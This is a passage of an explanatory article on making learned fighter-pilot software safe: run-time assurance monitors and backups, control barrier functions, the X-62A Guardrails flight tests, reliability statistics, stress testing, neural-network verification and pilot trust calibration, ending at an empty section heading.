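The standards body ASTM International has turned the idea into a general design for aircraft, F3269. Its committee wrote the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The untrusted part is a *complex function*, meaning anything that has not been through accepted aviation safety checks, including machine learning. In the standard's ground-collision example, the complex function also includes the pilot, who is licensed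 but may be disoriented or unconscious.

ASTM adds an *input manager*, which checks data before the monitor or the backup uses them. It rejects impossible values, looks for late or corrupted messages, and checks whether independent measurements agree.

The standard also separates the point at which the backup takes over from the limit it protects. For example, a designer might set the takeover at 1,500 feet and the limit at 1,000. The 500 feet between them must leave enough room for the system to read the sensors, detect the problem, switch to the backup and recover. If the aircraft drops below 1,000 feet, the run-time assurance system has failed, even if the aircraft hits nothing. Above 1,500 feet, the monitor may hand control back to the network, but designers should prevent the network and the backup from swapping control in quick succession, which engineers call *chattering*.

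Before any of this, the designer has to work out where the protection applies:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

Each backup works in a certain set of flight conditions, and each monitor can detect trouble in a certain set. The aircraft is protected only in conditions where at least one backup and at least one monitor work. If every monitor works down to the ground but no backup works below 500 feet, the aircraft is unprotected below 500 feet. The designer then has to build a backup that works lower down or keep the aircraft above 500 feet.

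Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the safety parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them. If a fault in the network could crash the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet the strictest level. This approach saves designers work because the system they must prove to that level is smaller and simpler. It can still be a lot of work, and the ASTM practice warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

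Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a conventional controller to back it up and a human pilot to back up both. They also describe a German study of a cargo drone in which the system ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual boundary, or *geofence*, so that it cannot fly over a populated area. A backup can therefore protect people on the ground without completing the mission.

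### Control barrier functions

A simple switch gives the network full control until the aircraft reaches the threshold, then takes all of it away. This suits a last-moment rescue but is clumsy for an agent that needs to fly close to its limits throughout a fight.

A *control barrier function* tightens the restriction gradually. Let $h$ be the safety margin, which is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The rule is

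$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

so the margin may shrink, but no faster than a chosen rate $\alpha$ times the margin itself. For an altitude floor, $h$ is the height above the floor. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 500 feet above it, the limit is 50 feet per second, and at the floor it is zero. The rule never stops the aircraft from climbing. If something has pushed the aircraft below the floor, $h$ is negative and the rule requires a climb.

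If the aircraft always descends as fast as the rule allows, its margin follows

$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

Suppose a rule limits an aircraft's descent rate, in feet per second, to one tenth of its height in feet above a set floor. An aircraft that starts 2,000 feet above the floor and descends as fast as the rule allows reaches 1,000 feet after about 7 seconds and 500 feet after about 14, but never reaches the floor. A filter can enforce this rule by changing the network's command only as much as needed to satisfy it. At 1,000 feet, a command to descend at 80 feet per second passes unchanged, and a command to descend at 150 is reduced to 100.

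The rate $\alpha$ has to suit the aircraft. An aircraft descending at the maximum allowed speed, $v = \alpha h$, must slow its descent by

$$\left|\frac{dv}{dt}\right| = \alpha v = \alpha^2 h$$

At 2,000 feet with $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 20 feet per second squared, or about 0.6 g. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the rule would permit a descent of 1,000 feet per second at the same height and then require a pull-up of more than 15 g, which an F-16 cannot do. A filter with the wrong rate can therefore let the aircraft reach a state where it cannot obey the rule.

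The altitude example also assumes that a controller can set the descent rate directly. A pilot in the X-62A commands pitch rate and roll rate instead. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, whose method flew on the aircraft in 2024, converts the pitch command into a commanded load factor $u$, the g-force requested from the aircraft. With the wings level, its simplified model is

$$\dot H = V\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{g}{V}(N - \cos\theta), \qquad \dot N = \frac{u - N}{\tau}$$

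Here $H$ is altitude, $V$ airspeed, $\theta$ the pitch angle, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $N$ the actual load factor and $\tau$ the aircraft's delay in responding. Dots mark rates of change. A command first changes the load factor, which then changes the pitch angle. The rate of climb or descent changes only after the pitch angle does.

The command $u$ does not appear in the equation for $\dot H$, so it cannot change the descent rate at once. If the jet is 500 feet above the floor and descending at 200 feet per second, no command will immediately cut that to 50. Rolling makes this worse, because in a steep bank much of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways. The rule therefore has to account for motion further ahead. Engineers can extend it to the rate at which the descent rate is changing, and so on until the command appears, which takes three steps in this model. Alternatively, they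 can simulate a backup manoeuvre, as the Guardrails team did.

### The Guardrails flights

Guardrails repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state. It checks that the aircraft can complete the turn and finds the smallest safety margin along the way, $m$. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}$$

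Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot's command passes through nearly unchanged. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant $\beta$ sets how early the backup begins to affect the command. If $\beta$ were 0.002 per foot, the backup would have a 2% share at a predicted margin of 2,000 feet and a 37% share at 500 feet. Guardrails draws on the theory of control barrier functions, but it relies on the backup turn being safe and does not calculate $dh/dt$ in flight.

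Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team flew 14 test points over five flights of the X-62A, and the system passed all of them. The human pilot was told to try to break the limits. In one test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g. In another, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. The pilot also flew straight at a geofence. Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it and held it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary. The last tests combined the geofence, the altitude floor and the g limits, and one of them lasted ten minutes.

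A test could pass even if a measurement exceeded its limit. The g-force went over by fractions of a g because Guardrails limited only the command, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed gently up and down as the learned pilot pushed toward the limit and the backup corrected it. The team could have reduced this motion by giving the backup more control, but preferred to leave more control with the learned pilot.

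Some tests also produced rapid losses of speed. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and its model left out the airspeed equation. An aircraft can stay above its floor, inside its geofence and below 4 g while becoming dangerously slow. The team suggests adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack.

These tests used a person trying to break the limits instead of a learned pilot. This is a demanding test, and perhaps a harder one than using an agent trained to respect the limits. But a person can't change commands 50 times a second, as some agents can, and might not set off the same oscillations. When the filter alters a command, the aircraft's response differs from what the agent's policy would have produced, and a policy trained without the filter may end up in states its training didn't cover. Developers can reduce this problem by including the filter in training, where researchers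 often call it a *shield*.

An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), combined a safety filter with a neural network, but only in simulation. The network flew a model of the X-62A based on flight data. The aircraft began on a course towards another aircraft, and the filter had to turn it away.

The HAVE HOLIDAYS team tested user-set limits on the X-62A in April 2026 and also put an autonomous agent from an outside developer on the aircraft, Kohler reports. The Air Force's announcement of the tests on 4 August did not include the limits, the results or the method behind the rules, according to The Aviationist. The detailed public evidence that such a filter works on a fighter therefore still comes from flights with a human at the controls.

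### What the limits leave out

A mathematical guarantee applies to the real aircraft only as far as its model of the aircraft is accurate. The Guardrails model treats the jet as a single point in still air that always moves in the direction its nose is pointing. That was good enough for the 2024 tests, apart from the small overshoots, but it would be less accurate in a violent manoeuvre. Predictions also get worse as the simulated recovery gets longer. Engineers can allow for a range of possible errors, but each allowance reduces the space in which the network may fly.

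Wrong sensor data are harder to plan for. If the altitude reading is 300 feet too high, the system will enforce a floor 300 feet too low. An input manager can reject an altitude of a million feet, but it may accept a believable error, especially if two sensors have the same error. Keeping away from other aircraft requires even more data. The infrared pod used in the X-62A's 2026 intercepts does not directly measure distance, so a monitor could not enforce a minimum separation of 1,000 feet with that pod alone.

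Limits can also conflict. Guardrails combines them by taking the smallest margin,

$$h = \min_i h_i$$

which identifies the most urgent limit but does not ensure that any manoeuvre can satisfy them all. The jet descending at 200 feet per second needed about 206 feet to level off at 4 g. If a designer lowers the g limit to 2 to protect the crew, it needs about 620 feet, so the aircraft has to start its recovery much higher. In the 2024 flights, one level turn could satisfy the floor, the ceiling and the geofence together. It might not be safe with another aircraft in the way, and the team has left collision avoidance for future work. For systems with several monitors, ASTM requires an *arbitrator* that chooses a single response when they disagree, perhaps the one with the lowest risk. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to make that choice.

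Intervening earlier gives more protection against slow sensors and poor models, but it also causes more needless interruptions. Guardrails began to intervene fairly far above the altitude floor, which its developers consider a weakness. A learned pilot won't switch the filter off, as human pilots may do with a system they don't trust, but it loses freedom to manoeuvre each time the filter intervenes. In a dogfight, an opponent who discovered the floor could escape by diving towards it.

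Some dangers are easy to turn into a limit once noticed. The agent in Have Remy that pushed its crew out of their seats broke no rule against negative g, but the Guardrails tests had a lower limit of 0.2 g, which would have ruled out that manoeuvre. Other dangers can't be expressed as numerical limits. The interceptor drone that chased a bird or some other aircraft could have stayed within every limit on height, speed and position while doing so. To stop it, a monitor would have to detect that it was following the wrong object. This would probably require another learned program, which would also need testing.

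## How much testing would show that failures are rare?

Run-time assurance can save an aircraft from a bad network, but the monitor and the backup can fail too. If failures of the whole system are rare, measuring how often they happen by counting them in flight would take far more flights than anyone can make.

### The rule of three

Suppose an aircraft has the same unknown chance $p$ of failing on every flight, and one flight does not affect the next. The chance of $n$ flights without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. As with Falco's five wins, the 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

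$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 flights can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

If all of the X-62A's 21 flights to September 2023 were trouble-free, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 13% on the failure rate per flight. An aircraft that failed on one flight in eight, on average, would still complete 21 flights without a failure about 6% of the time.

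The 21 flights don't justify even the 13% figure, because the formula assumes 21 trials of the same system and the team changed the software between flights. For a version that flew only once, $n$ is 1 and the limit is 95%. Also, the officials' report that nobody used the safety switch covered only the dogfights, which were some of the 21 flights.

Trials can also be too similar. A tester learns less from ten head-on passes flown on one afternoon, in the same weather and from the same starting positions, than from ten varied ones. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop the assumption that runs are independent and let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

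Civil aviation requires much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most frequently quoted requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, a figure that did not cover software faults. This is less extreme than it sounds because, by their estimate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. If $n$ counts hours instead of flights, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

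Military reliability requirements are often lower. An air force also has to protect its crews from the enemy, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that this favours sophisticated technology over the simple, conservative designs that fail least.

### The case against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They examined two possible ways around the problem and rejected both.

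One approach was to extrapolate from past improvement, since engineers normally fix each fault they find. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running. Faults that cause frequent failures are often fixed early, so those that remain rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

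A fix can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to regain confidence afterwards is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The same applies whenever developers retrain a learned pilot. Shield AI's fly-fix-fly cycle may well have improved its agent each time, but the count of failure-free flying had to start again after each change.

The other way to get around the problem was redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were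 independent. Some inputs are harder, whoever writes the program. Three networks trained in the same simulator would probably share some mistakes too.

### Faster simulation

Computers have become much faster since 1993. El Hariry and colleagues' simulator runs 19.5 million steps a second, which simulates about 54 hours of flight every second. If the policy could keep up with that rate, three billion hours would take about 21 months on one machine.

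The number of hours is no longer the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They argue that the doubt is then about the test equipment, including the program that decides whether each run succeeded. Three billion failure-free hours would put a tight limit on the failure rate in the simulator, but the simulator's errors would be the same in every hour.

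They also object to readers who say they set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They argued that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

### Starting from prior evidence

A tester who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer flights to become confident in it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests begin, but few people could honestly supply one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief about the failure rate. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method uses the prior distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable result.

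For example, suppose engineers want to show that a failure rate is at most $p$ = 1 in 1,000 flights. Before flying, they are 90% sure ($\theta = 0.9$) that it is at most $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, a good system fails at exactly the rate $\varepsilon$, and a bad one fails only just more often than $p$, which makes it hard to catch. After $n$ flights without a failure, their confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is

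$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

This reaches 95% after 830 flights, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

That saving is real but too small to make the civil target practical to test. With $p$ at one failure per billion hours and $\varepsilon$ at a tenth of that, the same 90% belief reduces the required testing from three billion hours to 830 million. A stronger belief would reduce it further, but engineers who start out 95% sure already have the confidence they wanted from testing. Littlewood and Strigini had made this objection in 1993, arguing that conclusions about extreme claims depend almost entirely on the prior belief, which therefore needs its own scientific justification.

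*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) recommends the method for self-driving cars whose design gives strong reason to expect safety before road testing. It is hard to see what would justify that expectation for a network whose weights nobody can explain. Past successes with the same training procedure help only a little. If all $n$ systems produced by a procedure have succeeded, and the tester initially considered every success rate equally likely, the expected chance that the next system succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 86% after five successes.

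*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the tests must use the same version of the software that the claim is about. The X-62A flights did not meet this condition.

### Dividing the problem

The most useful way to address the limits of testing learned pilots is probably through system architecture. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design a system so that its reliability does not depend on quantities they cannot measure accurately.

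Run-time assurance can reduce the testing needed, because testers can check the network and its backup separately. Suppose the backup has to rescue the network less than once in 1,000 hours, and fails in fewer than one rescue in 10,000. The aircraft then crashes less than once in ten million hours. Testers would need 30 million hours without a crash to show that directly. To show the two parts separately, they need 3,000 hours in which the network needs no rescue, plus 30,000 successful rescues. They can stage the rescues, much as the Guardrails pilots deliberately flew at the limits.

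However, the staged rescues have to resemble the ones the network will cause. If the network tends to get into trouble where the backup is weak, or if one false altitude reading misleads both, multiplying the two rates gives far too low an estimate. This is the same mistake as assuming that three programs fail independently.

A simple backup also has the advantage that it might contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini call the chance of this the "probability of perfection". They count good engineering practice and proofs as evidence for it, but nobody could make a similar case for the network.

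### Searching for likely failures

Most simulated flights of a good system are uneventful, so testers learn almost nothing from them. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train a separate program to cause failures. This program controls the simulator's disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and the other pilot's behaviour, while the system being tested flies the aircraft.

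An unlimited opponent would simply send a hurricane. The search therefore looks for the sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that solves

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in failure}$$

where $P(x_t)$ is how likely the simulator makes each disturbance, given what has happened so far. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best score belongs to the most likely path to a failure. Three disturbances with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, beat a single one-in-a-million disturbance.

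*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, the next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, which gives pilots instructions when aircraft come too close together. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator included models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and was too complicated for the search for failures to set each disturbance directly. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search instead chose seeds for the simulator's random number generators. A seed determines the numbers a generator produces, so the same seeds always replay the same encounter. The search didn't need access to the internal workings of the collision-avoidance system, so the method would also work on a neural network.

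It found several kinds of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also compared the prototype with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, and the comparison made them more confident that ACAS X would be considerably safer. Their results went into the certification case, and the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X.

"Most likely" means most likely in the simulator. If the simulated pilots obey instructions more promptly than real ones, the search will underestimate the probability of a slow response and may miss the failures it causes. It can't find a failure that depends on a force the simulator leaves out. A search may also find nothing because it didn't try the scenarios that lead to failure. Even a search that finds failures doesn't give a failure rate, because it finds some paths to failure but doesn't add up the probabilities of all of them.

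### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* does estimate a rate. Testers make the dangerous conditions more common in simulation than in reality, then give each failure less weight to compensate. The estimate from $N$ simulated flights is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if flight $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $f$ is the real probability of the conditions $x_i$, and $q$ is the probability the testers gave them.

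Suppose a sensor breaks on one flight in 10,000, and one flight in 100 with a broken sensor ends in a crash. The crash rate is one in a million, so ordinary simulation needs about 100 million flights to produce 100 crashes. If the testers break the sensor in half of their flights, they need only 20,000. Each crash with a broken sensor gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and 100 such crashes give the right answer:

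$$\hat p = \frac{100 \times 0.0002}{20{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

The method depends on knowing where the failures are. In this example, the testers saw no crashes in the 10,000 flights with a working sensor. By the rule of three, that shows only that the crash rate on such flights is below about three in 10,000, a limit 300 times the rate they were trying to measure. A single crash in that half would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Adaptive stress testing can help by finding the dangerous conditions before the sampling starts.

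The method also depends on $f$. If the real sensor breaks on one flight in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Running more simulations will not correct this error, so someone has to measure how often real sensors break.

### Proving that a network obeys a rule

*Formal verification* can check every input in a range instead of a sample. The best-known early example checked 45 small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible instructions, such as a hard left turn. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. Verification might check that a network never advises a turn towards an aircraft in a certain position, whatever the exact distance and speeds.

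Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once every neuron's state, on or off, is known, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can check the property. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that adapts the simplex method for linear problems to ReLU neurons. It avoids most of the combinations by fixing a neuron's state only when necessary.

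Many newer tools start with rough bounds and divide the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

To prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5, a tool first bounds each term by 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the two terms can never both be large. The tool then splits the range at zero. On each side one term vanishes, so $y$ is at most 1, which completes the proof. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that rough bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes" but says the approach works well in practice.

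Verification tools have improved quickly since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three of the 13 competing tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, meaning inputs for which a network broke the rule. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that looks for counterexamples with a standard search, found only 38 of those 47, so testing by search alone would have missed nine.

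### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had also included the year before. The winning tool in both years was α,β-CROWN. Its 2026 results show that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

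| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The VGGNet16 properties require the network to keep its answer when an image is altered slightly, in anything from one pixel to all of them. They cover only small changes to particular images, so they do not establish that the network recognises what is in a picture it has not seen. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the organisers of that benchmark had removed the easy cases.

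Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier written mostly by an AI model in two months, came second overall with no penalties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because it leaves out most cases with a known counterexample. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

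Researchers have also obtained guarantees for much larger networks by asking a narrower question. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Separately for each prompt, the method calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the response satisfies a given property, such as not leaking private data.

Learned pilots can be small by these standards. The altitude-holding policy of El Hariry and colleagues has 11 inputs and two outputs, so it is closer to ACAS Xu than to an image classifier. But most of these proofs cover a single decision, and a flight is a long series of decisions in which each one changes the inputs to the next. A proof about a whole flight therefore also needs equations for how the aircraft moves.

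The quadcopter controller in the table is an example. Its properties concern stability, meaning roughly that the drone returns to steady flight after a disturbance. To make the proof possible, the researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second small network that imitates them. The tools proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12, but all 80 are about the imitation. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that, in general, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself.

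Even with perfect equations, engineers have to write down the property they want to prove. For the altitude policy, it might be that the network never lowers the nose when the aircraft is well below its target and flying fast enough to climb. For a dogfight, they could set a minimum distance or altitude and try to prove that the learned pilot stays within that limit, but this would not show that the pilot fights well.

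## Do human pilots trust the system as much as it deserves?

A learned pilot can fly well and still be of little use if the human on board doesn't trust it enough to look away. DARPA set up Air Combat Evolution to address this problem. According to the programme's official page, DARPA's *ACE*, the aim was to increase trust in combat autonomy, with dogfighting as the test case. The learned pilot would do the manoeuvring while the human chose targets and weapons and directed other, uncrewed aircraft. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), which announced the programme, describes the human's new role as mission commander.

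DARPA wanted pilots to have *calibrated trust*, meaning that they rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies. If pilots check every turn the program makes, they have no attention left for other work and gain nothing over flying the aircraft themselves. But they still need to check sometimes, because otherwise they will miss the program's errors.

### Over-trust and under-trust

DARPA hired SoarTech, one of the AlphaDogfight teams, to develop ways of measuring pilots' trust and new cockpit displays. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presented the company's work using definitions that Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada had published in 2020. They compare three probabilities. $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the chance that the automation succeeds at a task, $P_{\text{man}}$ is the chance that the person would succeed by hand, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the person's own estimate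 of $P_{\text{auto}}$. Over-trust means

$$P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}$$

and under-trust means

$$P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

Suppose a pilot would win a fight 60% of the time and the program would win it 40% of the time. A pilot who believes the program would win 80% of the time over-trusts it and leaves it in control. If the program would win 80% of the time but the pilot believes it would win only 40%, the pilot takes over and wins less often than the program would have.

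Under these definitions, an error in trust counts only if it leads to the wrong choice of who flies. A pilot who thinks the program is 95% reliable when it is actually 80% reliable may still be right to let it fly, and in that case the error is not over-trust. But the same pilot may check on the program too rarely, and ACE was largely about how often pilots should check.

### In the back seat of an L-29

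The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory used the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, for ACE's flights studying pilot trust. Test pilots sat in the back and worked on a battle-management task while the aircraft manoeuvred. Sensors recorded the pilots' physiological responses, and researchers began tracking where their heads and eyes pointed.

A human, not a learned pilot, moved the controls. According to Aerospace Testing International, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out control inputs that an AI had generated, so that the AI appeared to be flying. Johns Hopkins APL, the programme's technical adviser on trust, describes the front-seat pilot as "acting as the AI". The tactics came from a program if the first account is right, but a person may have chosen them if the second is.

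In either case, the person in front could smooth out a rough command or refuse a dangerous one. A human with a colleague in the back seat is also unlikely to push the aircraft into a turn that lifts them both out of their seats, as an agent did in Have Remy. The flights could therefore have produced more trust than a real learned pilot would earn, though they could have produced less if the evaluators were suspicious of anything called AI.

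The substitution made sense in 2021, when no ACE agent had yet flown a full-sized aircraft. After the L-29 flights, DARPA ran a trust exercise in simulators in January 2023 and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. Those flights would have tested trust in a program that was actually flying the aircraft, but no results from them appear to be public. The L-29s no longer need a stand-in either, since AI sent commands directly to the jets' autopilots in a later Lockheed Martin test covered by The War Zone. A human battle manager gave the orders in that test, which did not measure trust.

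### What gaze, heart rate and takeovers can show

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a live-flight experiment with nine pilots and nine dogfight scenarios. The pilots monitored what the researchers call an autonomous agent while doing a mission manager's task. During the flight, the researchers calculated three possible signs of trust: how often the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and how hard the pilot was working mentally. They checked these against conventional questionnaires.

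The cross-check measure compares the time a pilot spends watching the agent with the time spent on the other task. A pilot who spends 15 seconds of a minute looking outside and 45 on battle management has a ratio of one third. The right ratio depends on how quickly trouble can develop. Looking down for five seconds at a time may be safe while the aircraft are far apart, but not in a head-on pass like those of 2023, when a collision could be about a second away.

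Workload and physiology are harder to interpret as measures of trust. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how a pilot's workload changes with the distance between the aircraft, their relative position and the information in the cockpit. All of these can change while trust stays the same. A pilot's heart may race because an opponent is close behind, whether the pilot or the system is flying. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, did not use physiological measures in their study of US Army aviators because they considered that these track arousal, and so stress, more than trust.

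Takeovers seem to be the most direct evidence of pilots' trust, but a low count can reflect either a reliable system or an inattentive pilot. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, proposed judging combat autonomy by hours per disengagement, after the miles per disengagement that self-driving car companies report. An agent that flies 100 hours with four takeovers scores 25. A pilot who has stopped paying attention never takes over, so complete over-trust produces a perfect score. The safety pilots in the X-62A dogfights never used their takeover switch, which is ambiguous in principle for the same reason, though they were on board to watch. Javorsek's slides include the warning that distance alone does not build sufficient trust without an engaged operator.

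People also take over from systems they consider safe. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews some 200 hours of tests on a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The paper does not describe the autopilot as learned. The test pilot sometimes took over on the ground out of impatience, because the autopilot accelerated and braked more gently than a person would. During take-off and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, a sign of doubt that would not show up in a count of takeovers.

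The same tests included a plausible case of under-trust. To measure the aircraft's stability, either a pilot or the autopilot had to rock it back and forth at increasing speeds. Pilots accepted larger and faster motions when they were flying than when the autopilot was, although they knew that the autopilot had finer control. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two pilots and three engineers who rated their own trust afterwards from recordings. But it suggests that people are more comfortable when they are in control, whether or not they are safer.

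### Telling the pilot when to look

A display might redirect pilots' attention if they watch the automation at the wrong times. SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit in which a program nominally flew the dogfight and the pilot could take over at any time. The headset showed whether the program classified its position as attacking, defending or neutral, the program's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of the direction and strength of coming g-forces.

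Taylor reports that pilots found the first of these useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The estimated chance of winning was hard to calculate. The g warning did not fully work in time for the evaluation, and would have mattered more in an aircraft that actually pulled g. The programs also revised their assessments several times a second, so the display had to update more slowly for pilots to read it. Taylor points out that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lead the pilot to trust the system less.

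Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested the idea in flight, in work partly funded by ACE. During live manoeuvres, pilots worked on combat tasks other than flying, with and without what the researchers call an attention calibration system. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. According to the abstract, performance and trust rose and workload fell with the system on. The abstract does not give the size of these changes or the number of pilots.

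Better performance with less effort is useful to a pilot who is supposed to be running a battle. The rise in trust is harder to judge, because it is an improvement if the pilots had trusted the system too little but a danger if they already trusted it too much. A stricter test would include agents that sometimes make serious mistakes, and would measure whether the system gets the pilot to look up in time. Pilots should then come to trust the good agents more and the bad ones less.

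This study also used stand-ins, because Smith and Schnell only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft. Their results therefore describe how pilots behave when they believe, or act as if, an agent is flying, but don't measure how well a learned pilot flies.

### Stated trust and actual use

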